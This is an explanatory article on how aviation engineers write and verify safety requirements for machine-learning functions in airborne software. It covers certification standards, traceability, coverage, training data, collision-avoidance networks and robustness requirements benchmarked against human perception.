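# Writing safety and security requirements for machine-learning functions in airborne software

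## How requirements work in airborne software

Airborne software runs in an aircraft's onboard equipment, such as its flight controls, engine controllers, displays and brakes. A regulator must approve the aircraft before it enters service. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and in Europe it is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). The company seeking approval, called the applicant, must use written requirements to show that the software does what it should and nothing harmful. A requirement is a statement of something that the aircraft, one of its systems or a piece of software must do. Engineers write requirements at several levels, each more detailed than the one above, until a programmer can write code from them.

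A machine-learning function, by contrast, gets its behaviour from examples. Engineers collect the examples, and a training program uses them to set thousands or millions of numbers in a mathematical model. Nobody writes down most of what the finished model does. Manufacturers still want to use such models, at first mostly for image processing and complex algorithms. Regulators intend to fit them into the existing approval system as far as they can.

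That system relies on requirements because testing alone cannot show whether complex software is safe. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on the safety of aircraft systems, allows exhaustive testing for simple equipment. For integrated or complex systems, engineers may be unable to determine all the possible states, or there may be too many tests to run. Applicants then use development assurance, which is planned, systematic work that gives adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in requirements, design and implementation.

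### The governing documents

Four industry documents each cover part of this work. SAE International's *Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), usually called ARP4754B, covers the aircraft and its systems, from defining their functions to checking the finished design. Its companion, SAE International's *Guidelines for Conducting the Safety Assessment Process on Civil Aircraft* (2023), or ARP4761A, covers methods for finding out how systems can fail and how bad the results would be. DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers software, and RTCA's DO-254 covers electronic hardware. Separate process standards cover deliberate attacks.

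All four are means of compliance, not laws. A means of compliance is a method that an authority accepts for showing that a regulation is met. The FAA accepts DO-178C through an advisory circular, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017). An applicant may propose another method, but one who chooses DO-178C must follow it in every applicable respect. Acceptance can lag behind publication. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the FAA's circular on systems development still names the older ARP4754A, while EASA issued a memorandum covering ARP4754B in December 2024.

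### From aircraft function to safety requirement

In 2011 SAE published a worked example, AIR6110, which follows the wheel brakes of an imaginary airliner with 300 to 350 seats. *Formal Design and Safety Analysis of AIR6110 Wheel Brake System* (Bozzano, Cimatti and colleagues, 2015) rebuilds the example as mathematical models and checks them by computer. The aircraft function is to "provide primary stopping force". Hydraulic pressure brakes eight wheels, and a computer called the braking system control unit turns the pilot's pedal movements into a command for each wheel.

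Work starts with a functional hazard assessment, which lists how each function can fail and how severe the effects would be. At aircraft level, engineers can do this without knowing how the function will be built. For braking, they ask what happens if the brakes do nothing on landing, act on one side only, or come on when nobody has pressed a pedal. They then place each failure condition in one of five severity classes, according to its effects on the aircraft, the crew and everyone else.

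The class determines the quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable average probability of the event, and the design assurance level (DAL), which is the rigour required in development. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* matches the five levels to the five classes for transport aeroplanes.

| Severity class | Typical effect | Allowed probability per flight hour | DAL |
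|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ or less ("extremely improbable") | A |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | About 10⁻⁷ or less ("extremely remote") | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | About 10⁻⁵ or less ("remote") | C |
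| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | About 10⁻³ or less ("probable"); no calculation needed | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

The match is looser for other aircraft. The FAA roadmap suggests that level D may be enough for a small drone, even for a system whose failure could lead to loss of control.

For the brakes, the assessment produces safety requirements such as these two, slightly simplified: loss of all wheel braking during landing or a rejected take-off shall be extremely remote, and unintended braking of all wheels during the take-off roll after V1 shall be extremely improbable. V1 is the speed beyond which the crew can no longer safely abandon the take-off. Before V1, unintended braking that locks every wheel need only be extremely remote, because the aircraft still has room to stop. Much the same malfunction falls into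 a different class a few seconds later, so a hazard assessment has to consider each phase of flight separately.

These requirements shape the design. The example in AIR6110 begins with one hydraulic circuit and one control unit. The designers add a second of each after a preliminary safety assessment, then replace the two control units with a single two-channel unit after a cost study. A check of the safety requirements then shows that the design does not prevent the different braking modes from operating together, so the designers move one component and give a valve an extra input. Bozzano and colleagues found that this flaw affected more of the four designs than AIR6110 had reported, and that the engineers could have caught it when they drew up the second.

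No single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Two channels running identical code protect against a broken circuit board but not against an error in the code, because both will make the same mistake on the same input.

Software does not fit the probability figures well either. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a valve will break. Code does not wear out, and an error in it produces the same wrong output each time the triggering input recurs, so by convention engineers give software no failure rate. They use the DAL instead. DO-178C sets 71 objectives at level A and 26 at level D, and the applicant must produce evidence for each. Rockwell Collins' *Formal Methods and DO 178C* (2012), a set of slides from an avionics manufacturer, remarks that the previous edition, DO-178B,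 gave no explicit rationale for the grading. Nobody has shown by calculation that meeting the level A objectives yields software good enough for a 10⁻⁹ system. Engineers rely on judgement and a good record in service to make that connection.

### From system requirement to source code

AIR6110 stops at the system level. An invented continuation for the anti-skid function, with made-up figures, could run like this:

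- System requirement: the control unit shall prevent any wheel from locking under braking while the aircraft is moving faster than 10 metres per second.
- High-level requirement: while ground speed is above 10 metres per second, the software shall set a wheel's brake command to zero within 20 milliseconds of that wheel's speed falling more than 15 per cent below ground speed.
- Low-level requirement: every 5 milliseconds, for each wheel, compute slip = (ground speed − wheel speed) / ground speed. If ground speed exceeds 10 and slip exceeds 0.15, set the brake command to 0.
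- Source code: `if (ground_speed > 10.0 && slip > 0.15) brake_cmd = 0;`

A high-level requirement states what the software must do, and the software team develops it from the system requirements. A low-level requirement is detailed enough for a programmer to write code from it without further information. Each item references the one above it. This traceability lets a reviewer follow any line of code up to the aircraft function, or follow a hazard down to the code that deals with it.

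Besides traceability, reviewers look for several other qualities. A requirement must be unambiguous and verifiable, so it should say "release the brake within 20 milliseconds" rather than "release the brake quickly". It must also be correct, so somebody has to confirm that 15 per cent is the right threshold for these tyres on a wet runway. Finally, the set of requirements must be complete. The low-level requirement above is incomplete because its formula divides by zero when the aircraft is standing still and the ground speed is zero.

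It is hard to make requirements correct and complete. Aviation engineers call checking the requirements themselves validation, and checking the product against its requirements verification. A program can pass every verification test and still be dangerous if it implements a bad requirement. This problem occurs in conventional avionics. In *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, a Boeing study sponsored by the FAA, DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) examined eight real scenarios and questioned specialists. They traced the problems to four root causes: incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements; faulty implementation of correct requirements; poor planning; and inadequate analysis of the effects of changes.

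A derived requirement is one that engineers cannot trace directly to a higher-level requirement. For example, the software designers may decide that the program should check its own memory for corruption and declare the control unit invalid if the check fails, even though no braking requirement includes such a check. *DO-178C Software Requirements for Avionics Engineers and Managers*, from the training company AFuzion, gives this sort of health monitoring as a typical case.

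Derived requirements must go back to the safety assessment, as the brake example shows. When the control unit becomes invalid, a valve shuts off pressure to the main hydraulic circuit. Braking then passes to the second circuit, in which the pedals work the valves mechanically and the wheels brake in pairs. A false alarm from the memory check, which a programmer sees as routine good practice, therefore changes how the brakes behave at touchdown, when the pilots need them. Only the people doing the safety assessment can judge whether that is acceptable and how often it may happen.

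### Requirements-based testing and structural coverage

Under DO-178C, testers derive test cases from the requirements rather than the code, because tests written from the code would only confirm that it does what it does. For the anti-skid requirement, a tester might set ground speed to 50 metres per second and wheel speed 16 per cent lower, and expect a zero command within 20 milliseconds. With wheel speed 14 per cent lower, the command should not change. Other tests use abnormal values, such as a wheel speed that no real wheel could reach, to check whether the software handles them.

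While these tests run, a tool records which parts of the code they exercise. This is called structural coverage, and the requirements for it are stricter at higher DALs. At level C, the tests must execute every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision evaluate to both true and false. Level A adds modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition within a decision can change the result by itself. The two conditions in the `if` statement above need only three tests: one with both conditions true, one with only the speed condition true, and one with only the slip condition true.

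Coverage is useful mainly for finding gaps, such as code that no requirement accounts for. Suppose the programmer noticed the division by zero and added a line that sets slip to zero when the aircraft is stationary. If no requirement mentions a stationary aircraft, there may be no test for one, and the coverage report will show that the line never ran. The team then has to explain the line. Here the code is sensible and the requirement is missing, so they write one, send it to the safety assessment as a derived requirement, and test it. If the unexecuted code had been a leftover debugging routine that applied full brakes, they would have removed it. Tests based on requirements find code that fails to do what was asked. Together with coverage, they support the aim of showing that software "implements requirements and nothing else", as the Rockwell Collins slides put it.

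The method can miss situations that nobody thought of. Such a situation may have no requirement, code or test, and coverage will still reach 100 per cent. Engineers rely on validation and the hazard assessment to catch these omissions.

### Supervised learning

Supervised learning produces a function from examples with known answers. The Air Current, an aviation news publication, gives the example of a system that spots other traffic, for which people mark the objects in camera images as aeroplanes, birds or drones. Each image with its correct answer, or label, is one labelled example.

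The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In a neural network, the most common kind of model in these proposals, the input passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple non-linear function. For an image, the input is a list of pixel values and the output is a set of scores, such as 0.7 for "aeroplane".

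Training adjusts the weights until the outputs come close to the labels. A loss function measures how far off an answer is. A common choice for classification is the negative logarithm of the score given to the correct label, so that a score of 0.7 costs about 0.36 and a score of 0.1 costs about 2.3. For n examples with inputs xᵢ and labels yᵢ, the training program tries to make the average loss small:

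L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ)

Here f is the model, w stands for all its weights and ℓ is the loss on one example. The program calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce L, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this many thousands of times. The engineers choose the examples, the form of the model and the loss function, but not the individual weights.

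A model with enough weights can do very well on its training examples and badly on new ones. A model used in flight must generalise, which means performing well on inputs from its operating domain that were not in its training data. To measure how well it does this, engineers divide their data into three sets. The program uses the training set to adjust the weights. Engineers use the validation set to compare candidate models and decide when to stop training. Those choices gradually fit the model to the validation data as well, so engineers hold back a test set for a final measurement. If they alter the model after seeing the test results and test again on the same data, the measurement loses its value.

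"Validation" can be a confusing term. In aviation, it means checking that the requirements are right, whereas in machine learning, a validation set is data used to tune a model.

After training, engineers can freeze the model by fixing its weights as constants in the onboard software. On suitable hardware, a frozen model can be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. In its roadmap, the FAA calls this "learned AI" and distinguishes it from "learning AI", which keeps changing in operation and which the agency regards as a research topic. A manufacturer may collect data in service and train a better version, but must assure the new version before it flies. Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020) concluded in *AFE 87*, the report of a joint project by manufacturers, NASA and the FAA, that the first machine-learning systems in commercial aviation would be frozen. The standard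 now in preparation starts with frozen models trained by supervised learning.

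## Why a trained function is hard to specify

Freezing a model makes its output repeatable, but engineers still have to write down what the output should be. They give several reasons why this is hard for a learned function. These reasons vary in strength and do not apply equally to every function.

### Functions that are easier to show than to describe

Engineers often choose machine learning because they can collect examples of the right answer but cannot write a rule for it. *EUROCAE WG114* (Gabreau, Pesquet-Popescu and Kaakai, 2021), a talk by leaders of the group drafting an aviation standard for machine learning, gives the example of pedestrian detection. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel values, although most people can point to the pedestrians in a photograph.

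Even a requirement that looks simple can fail to capture what its author meant. *The importance of intent* (Ashmore) gives the example of a requirement that thrust reversers, which turn engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft, should be available only on the ground. A programmer cannot code "on the ground" directly, so the designers might fit a weight-sensing switch to each main landing-gear leg and require a signal from both. A damaged switch would then keep the reversers locked after a normal landing, so the designers might also accept a signal from one switch if the wheel on that leg is turning fast enough. But on a wet runway the wheel may slide without turning, and in a crosswind the aircraft may touch down on one leg, which would satisfy the new rule while the other wheel is still in the air. The requirement was meant to hold in all weather and with broken parts, but its wording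 mentioned neither.

Ashmore's example concerns conventional software, so unstated intent is not unique to machine learning. But reviewers can read each version of the thrust-reverser rule and challenge it with a new case. If engineers instead trained a model on recorded landings, there would be no written rule to challenge, and the same gap would be a kind of landing that nobody had recorded. Ashmore recommends listing the important cases anyway, then asking how the training data represents each one and how the tests address it. For some equipment failures, collecting the data may be difficult or even unethical.

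Some learned functions do have a rule. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a talk by an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, separates vision from simpler functions that already have a conventional solution. Engineers use a network for these simpler functions to save memory or computing time.

### Training data in place of low-level requirements

In *Requirements Assurance in Machine Learning*, Banks and Ashmore (2019) regard training data as an abstract form of low-level requirements because it determines the software's behaviour, together with the learning algorithm and the structure of the network. They imagine a drone that must detect when it has landed on an unprepared strip, where weight-sensing switches would not work. The high-level requirement is easy to write. The software must use the drone's acceleration, height and airspeed to classify it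 as in the air, on approach, landing or landed. For conventional software, engineers would then write low-level requirements with a threshold for each sensor. For the trained function, they instead record landings, label them and train a network. Banks and Ashmore list nine areas in which engineers need confidence in the data.

They also assess machine learning against five general principles of software safety, and judge that current practice can adequately satisfy only two. Engineers can still identify safety requirements at system level and match the confidence they demand to the risk. But engineers struggle to preserve the intent of the requirements as they add detail, to demonstrate that the software satisfies them, and to identify new hazards that the software introduces.

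The claim describes well where the behaviour comes from, but data makes a poor requirement because each example covers only one case, rather than every case of a certain kind. Examples can also conflict. In a very smooth landing in wet conditions, accelerations are low and stray reflections make the laser altimeter read high, so the sensor readings may be almost the same as in flight but have a different label. Most importantly, data cannot be the whole specification, because a dataset with no wet landings would then be correct by definition. Somebody has to state separately what the data should contain.

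A trained function is also harder to trace to its requirements. In the anti-skid example, a reviewer can trace the 0.15 in the source code to the 15 per cent in the requirement. A network for the same job might contain thousands of weights such as −0.0372, each affecting the result for many inputs. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that people cannot interpret such weights, which limits direct links between requirements and implementation. In the 2023 talk, Cofer went further and called the traceability objectives irrelevant to machine learning, because no weight or line of code represents a design choice that anyone could trace to a specific requirement.

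Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024), in *ML meets aerospace*, trace high-level requirements to requirements on data and performance, and from there to particular datasets, training settings and measurements. Engineers can use this chain to explain why a certain image is in the training set, but not why the model responds to the image as it does. Luettig and colleagues accept that a gap remains between the requirements and the model's behaviour. The problem also arises outside aviation. Paterson and Habli (2025), who studied a lane-keeping system for cars, still count traceable safety requirements among the most significant challenges for machine learning.

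A trained function's lack of low-level requirements matters more at higher DALs. At level D, DO-178C may require assurance only for the high-level requirements, so the lack of low-level ones causes the applicant few problems. From level C upwards, the objectives cover every level of requirement.

### Full coverage from a single test

Most of a network's code consists of loops that multiply and add, and every input goes through them. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a single test therefore exercises every neuron, the small unit of calculation in each layer, and can produce 100 per cent structural coverage.

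An anti-skid network trained only on data from moving aircraft would have no separate line of code for a stationary one, so a code coverage report would not show that this case was missing from training. If the aircraft were stationary, the network would still produce a brake command, using the same multiplications as for any other input.

Coverage therefore no longer helps to show the "absence of unintended functions", which is one of its purposes according to DO-248C, a companion to DO-178C (quoted in Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems*, 2020). In conventional software, according to *Machine Learning and the Unknown Unknowns*, unintended behaviour can be traced to something identifiable, such as particular lines of code. In a learned function it may emerge from the data, and may appear only when a new input produces a combination of neuron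 outputs that never occurred in training.

As a substitute, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019) proposed four criteria inspired by MC/DC in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) objected that such criteria divide the possibilities so finely that natural examples are very sparse among them, while adversarial examples (inputs altered to cause errors) are everywhere. A test set could then score well and uncover many errors without covering the conditions an aircraft will meet. Dola and colleagues note that neural networks have no input specification, so testers cannot use one to divide up the inputs instead.

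Coverage never found situations that nobody had thought of, so the loss is limited. Engineers can partly make up for it by writing down a property and using a tool to search for violations. Cofer reports such a search on a collision-avoidance network. The network always turned its own aircraft away when another aircraft was flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but it did not always do so when the other aircraft was approaching and already at the minimum distance. The tool could find this fault only because somebody had first written down what the network should do.

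### Wrong outputs that engineers expect

If conventional software gives a wrong output, engineers look for a mistake in the requirements, design or code and correct it. For a learned function, the requirement itself may allow some wrong outputs. Luettig and colleagues give the example of a model that must recognise an object with 98 per cent probability. Such a model can meet the requirement and still be wrong in 2 per cent of cases.

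At ten images a second, an error rate of 2 per cent would mean about 12 wrong answers a minute. If the errors were scattered, the system could compare successive images and ignore the odd one out. If they all occurred at one unusual runway, the model could fail on every approach to it. The percentage is the same in both cases, so safety engineers also need to know which images cause the errors. They also need the figure to hold for images outside the test set, and Luettig and colleagues describe predicting this as an open area of research. Performance can also decline in service as conditions change, even if the developers made no mistake.

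Regulators already accept equipment with known rates of error, so probability in a requirement is not an obstacle in itself, and the contrast with existing systems is less sharp than it first appears. Luettig and colleagues cite satellite navigation, where one requirement is that the position be accurate to within 0.124 nautical miles (about 230 metres) 95 per cent of the time. They also cite automatic landing, where the rules set a target probability of about one in a million for touching down within 60 metres of the start of the runway.

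Engineers know a good deal about what causes satellite navigation errors, such as the positions of the satellites, and can correct some of them mathematically. Satellite navigation equipment must also warn the crew promptly when its data is unusable. A network's own scores are a poor basis for such a warning. Luettig and colleagues built a system that identifies the colour of LED lights on an aircraft from their electrical properties. Its classifying network made no mistakes on its training and validation data. When motors were connected or the sockets were left empty, the network classified every motor and empty socket as an LED, mostly with a score of 100 per cent. A second network, added to reject unfamiliar inputs, rejected the motors but not a different type of green LED with the electrical behaviour of a blue one.

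### The Statement of Concerns

In 2021 the standards body SAE and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, set out these problems in a joint Statement of Concerns. SAE published it in April as AIR6988, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, and EUROCAE published it in May as ER-022, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns*. The Statement of Concerns compares the existing standards for systems, software and hardware with the way engineers typically develop machine learning.

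Warwick, writing for Aviation Week in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*, summarised the conclusion that existing standards are not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry will have to develop new means of compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues made the narrower claim that traditional methods are "not sufficient on their own". This is compatible with keeping the conventional standards and adding to them, which is the approach the committee then took.

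The document raises the same difficulties as those above. Existing standards are based on specifications written by people and make no provision for those that come from data. Gaps in the data can lead to unintended behaviour that the usual checks are bad at finding. The document also says that designers and users may be unable to explain a model's outputs, and that conventional systems will have to cope with uncertainty in those outputs.

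The committee was formed in 2019 to write a new standard, so it was likely to conclude that one was needed. But the FAA and EASA have both endorsed its concerns. DEEL, a French working group on certification, reached a similar view. Pagetti (2022) lists "specifiability" as one of seven main challenges, along with data quality, robustness and verifiability.

### Verifying the behaviour instead of the implementation

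Some engineers think that existing assurance methods are adequate. *Certifying the Future* (Evans, 2025) quotes Kyle Ford of Collins Aerospace, who said on a panel at a business aviation conference, "I don't think we need to reinvent assurance". Ford thinks engineers should verify a function by its behaviour and its effect on the safety of the system, however it is implemented. In his view, pilots care that the function works and that it alerts them if it fails, not whether it uses a neural network. Collins had by then agreed a route to approval with the FAA for a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes.

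This view has considerable merit. At level D the existing rules already treat software largely as a black box. Engineers can also surround the model with conventional software that detects faults and switches to a safe mode, as Jean-Guillaume Durand of the air-taxi developer Joby Aviation told the same panel. Banks and Ashmore agree that such containment may solve some of the problems, but warn that it could cancel out the benefit of using machine learning. Durand also said that developers must prove that their training data fully represents the conditions of flight, which he considers hard but manageable. Conventional software does not require this proof, so the implementation does affect what an applicant has to show.

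To verify behaviour, a tester has to know the right output for each test. Ford's argument is strongest when another source can give the right output for any input and there are few enough inputs to check them all.

Collision avoidance can meet both conditions. The designers of ACAS X, a new generation of collision-avoidance systems, calculate the best advice for each situation in advance and store it in tables, which take up too much memory for current avionics. The one for horizontal manoeuvres is more than 2 gigabytes even after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A neural network can store nearly the same information in far less space.

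Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, treat the table as the formal specification. They train a network to reproduce it, run the network on every input in the table, and store each input it gets wrong, with the correct answer, in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the software uses the stored correction if there is one and the network's answer otherwise. The best networks were right for at least 97 per cent of the inputs, and the network and corrections together matched the original table on every input. They took up almost a thousand times less space than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times less for vertical advice.

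Most of the difficulties disappear in this case. A complete specification exists, nobody needs to interpret the weights, and an exhaustive test replaces structural coverage. The errors of up to 3 per cent can be listed as known cases, each with a correction. This case also counts against Banks and Ashmore's suggestion that machine learning is arguably inappropriate for a safety-related function whose exact behaviour engineers can specify, because here the exact specification makes it possible to check the network.

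The guarantee covers only the points in the table, not the values between them. Christensen and colleagues used simplified open-source versions of the system, and the horizontal version fixes the speed of both aircraft. The full tables are up to 10,000 times larger. Engineers also still have to validate the original table, because even an exhaustive comparison cannot show whether its advice is good.

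Cofer similarly thinks that a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs could eventually qualify even for level A, given rigorous data management and a justification that it has no unintended behaviour. Large vision networks cannot yet meet those objectives. Banks and Ashmore's landing detector is an intermediate case. It has only a few sensor inputs, so engineers could test closely spaced combinations of readings, but they have no table that gives the right answer for every combination.

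Vision meets neither condition. There are about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible greyscale images of just 100 by 100 pixels with 256 shades. Almost all of them are noise, but nobody has a formula that picks out the ones showing a runway. A tester can check the model against images that people have collected and labelled, but has no independent way to calculate the right answer for any other image.

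## Stating what the function must do

When no formula gives the right answer, engineers need something else to compare the output with, such as an existing algorithm, a physical measurement or human judgement. If none of these covers every input, they can still specify properties that the output must always have. But first they have to decide which output the requirement applies to.

### The ML constituent

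The rest of the aircraft seldom uses a network's output directly. In a camera system that detects other traffic, conventional software might first shrink each image to the network's input size and even out the brightness. The network then draws boxes around possible aircraft and gives each box a score. A second stage of conventional software discards low-scoring boxes, compares successive images and converts each remaining box into a bearing for the pilot. If the requirement covered only the network, the network could pass every test while an error in the last step gave the pilot the wrong bearing. A network that misses an aircraft in one image out of 20 may also be good enough if the later software can compensate for a miss in a single image.

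For this reason, the main requirement should be written for the ML constituent. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the draft standard for machine learning, defines a constituent as one or more models together with the data processing needed to run them, in hardware or software, treated as one unit for assurance. Development moves from the conventional system process to the new process at this point. The standard is still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the drafting group's web page, gives a target publication date of 31 December 2026.

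A constituent can contain several items, which are pieces of hardware or software that engineers each specify and assure as a unit. In the traffic system, the constituent might contain one software item that prepares the images, a processor and program that run the network, and another software item that calculates bearings. Engineers write a requirement for the whole constituent and then divide it among the items, for example by giving each a share of the permitted delay.

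A constituent can also be part of a single item, such as a small network that replaces one routine in a large flight-management program. Engineers then have to specify its inputs and outputs as variables inside the program, because a test of the whole program would mix the network's errors with those of the code around it.

*Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), a NASA report written partly for the FAA, uses a similar unit and gives sample requirements at several levels. Some concern an aircraft that taxis by camera. At system level, the probability of straying more than 8 metres from the centre line shall be at most 0.001. At component level, the component shall output the cross-track error (the sideways distance from the line) within a set time of receiving an image, with a probability of at least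 0.98. At model level, the output shall not change by more than a set amount from one moment to the next.

Steering also affects whether the aircraft stays on the taxiway, so engineers cannot test the component against the system requirement alone. But the component requirement is incomplete as worded, because any number delivered on time would satisfy it. It also needs to specify what the number should be close to.

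### Agreement with an existing algorithm or table

The easiest reference is software that already does the job. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins Aerospace's cruise-altitude network replaces an algorithm that needs a lot of computation. Engineers can run an old algorithm and a new network on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Agogino and colleagues give this sample requirement, slightly simplified, for a network with inputs x and y: when the inputs match a reference point, the output shall be within 0.01 of the reference value.

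A tolerance like this may not suit a network that chooses between actions. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes a collision-avoidance network that scores every possible action, and the system takes the action with the lowest score. Suppose the reference scores are 5.00 for a left turn and 5.01 for a right turn. The network could output 5.01 and 5.00, both within the tolerance, and the aircraft would turn right instead of left. One such swap may do little harm because the two actions are almost equally good, but a series of swaps could make the aircraft weave from side to side. The requirement for such a function should therefore cover the chosen action, and perhaps how often it may change.

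Even full agreement with a table does not prove that the advice is safe. Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions*, trained networks to reproduce a simplified collision-avoidance table and then checked safety separately. For each piece of advice, they defined the region in which a system could safely give it, using straight-line boundaries so that a verification tool could handle them. With the tool, they found thousands of inputs at which a network gave advice outside its safe region.

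*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) analyses whole encounters rather than single pieces of advice. The method bounds the network's outputs, then works out every way an encounter could develop, given limits on how the aircraft can move. Networks inspired by ACAS X proved safe for horizontal or vertical manoeuvres within those limits, but some encounters became potentially unsafe when the limits were loosened. The proof therefore depends on an assumption about how both aircraft fly, and that assumption belongs in the requirement.

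In *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues say that networks of this kind cannot be certified for aircraft without exhaustive safety verification. That may be right for collision avoidance, but requiring it of every function would be excessive. Collins's cruise-altitude network, for example, only advises the pilot and is at level D. Collins gave the FAA a description of the network's design, operating conditions and training, along with test results.

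### Agreement with a measurement

Many functions estimate something that an instrument can measure. For the taxiing aircraft, testers could use precise satellite receivers to record the true distance from the centre line. A hypothetical requirement is that the distance reported by the function shall be within 0.5 metres of the recorded distance in 95 per cent of images.

Requirements that include probabilities need careful wording. In one sample requirement from Agogino and colleagues, the cross-track error shall not exceed ±X with confidence Y per cent. The limit could apply to how far the aircraft strays, which depends on the steering as well as the camera, or to the error in the estimate. "Confidence" could mean the share of images for which the limit holds, or how sure the testers are of their result. If 19 out of 20 test images are within the limit, the share is 95 per cent, but the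 testers have little reason to be sure about the next thousand. Agogino and colleagues warn that probabilities make requirements in ordinary language even more ambiguous.

The reference must also be more accurate than the function it checks. If the recorded distance may be wrong by up to 0.2 metres and the tolerance is 0.5 metres, testers can be certain an estimate is within tolerance only when it differs from the record by 0.3 metres or less.

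Some quantities are hard to measure. In ForMuLA, a joint project with EASA that Cofer outlines, Collins worked on a network that estimates the remaining useful life of equipment. Nobody knows a part's remaining life until the part fails, so an operator that replaces parts early will rarely find out.

### Agreement with people

When the input is an image, human judgement is often the only available reference for the correct output. The simplest requirement could be that the constituent shall give the same label as human annotators for at least 98 per cent of test images. This is easy to check, but annotators make mistakes. The requirement also does not specify how well the constituent should perform when frost or blur makes an image worse than those in the test set.

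Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, proposed a more exact way to use human performance. If a change to an image does not affect people's decisions, it should not affect the machine's either. To turn this principle into a requirement, they had to measure how much change people tolerate.

They first needed a scale. The setting on a brightness control would not do, because brightening a dark picture makes objects easier to see and brightening a pale one makes them harder to see. They used visual information fidelity (VIF), an established estimate of how much of an image's visible information survives a change, and defined the visual change as

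Δᵥ = 1 − VIF

Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the image, count as 0. A value of 1 means that nothing recognisable is left.

About 2,000 people, recruited online, then looked at images for a fifth of a second each and decided whether they showed a car. The researchers had altered the images in eight ways, including frost, blur and lower contrast, which they chose with the help of a checklist of hazards in computer vision. For each kind of alteration, they used a statistical test to find the Δᵥ at which people's answers became significantly worse. For frost, this led to two requirements:

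- For Δᵥ up to 0.84, accuracy on the altered images shall be no lower than on the originals.
- For Δᵥ up to 0.91, the share of answers that stay the same after the alteration shall be no lower than it is for barely altered images.

The frost requirement on unchanged answers needs no labels, because testers compare the machine's answers only with each other.

Hu and colleagues tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95 per cent confidence, though some came close. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used network, fell only from 99.5 to 99.1 per cent when the researchers added random noise to the images. A network for small, low-resolution images lost eight percentage points of accuracy when they changed the contrast. Nobody had trained these networks on the full range of changes that people tolerate, so the failures do not show that the requirements cannot be met.

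These requirements are not enough on their own, because they only compare a machine's performance on altered images with its performance on the originals. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network recognises only one in three images, whether original or altered, and still meets the accuracy requirement. Engineers must therefore also set a minimum for performance on clear images. The human thresholds come from very brief glances, and a pilot who could look for several seconds might tolerate more frost. The thresholds also vary with the kind of image. For low-resolution images, the accuracy threshold for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84, so an avionics maker would have to repeat the experiment with pictures from its own camera.

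Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, extended the method to 14 kinds of alteration, 16 categories of object and 7,718 participants. Instead of looking for a threshold, they plotted accuracy against Δᵥ all the way from 0 to 1, with one curve for people and another for each network. They then calculated an index:

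1 − (average human lead over the network) / (average human accuracy)

People's lead counts as zero wherever the network is more accurate. If people's accuracy averages 0.80 and their lead averages 0.08, the index is 0.9. An index of 1 means that the network is at least as accurate as people at every level of change. No network in the study matched people over the whole range in both accuracy and consistency, though a few did slightly better at certain levels. The scale works only for changes to the pixels, such as noise and blur, not for geometric changes such as a tilted view.

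Human performance may also be too low a standard. Pilots can easily overlook a distant aircraft, and a requirement based on what they notice would allow a camera system to miss it too.

### Properties that must always hold

Engineers can sometimes rule out wrong outputs even when they cannot say which output is right. Agogino and colleagues give two examples: an angle shall lie between −90 and +90 degrees, and a certain output shall never exceed 1.1, whatever the input. Researchers have verified about 50 safety-related properties for ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X, according to *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* by Genin, Papusha and colleagues. One is that the system shall not raise an alert if the other aircraft is far away and much slower.

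A verification tool can check such a property for every input in a region, which no finite number of tests can do. These networks consist mostly of weighted sums, followed by a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The tool can therefore treat a network as a large set of linear equations, with two possibilities at each neuron. It adds the input conditions and the negation of the property, then searches for a solution. Any solution is an input that violates the property, and if there is none, the property holds throughout the region.

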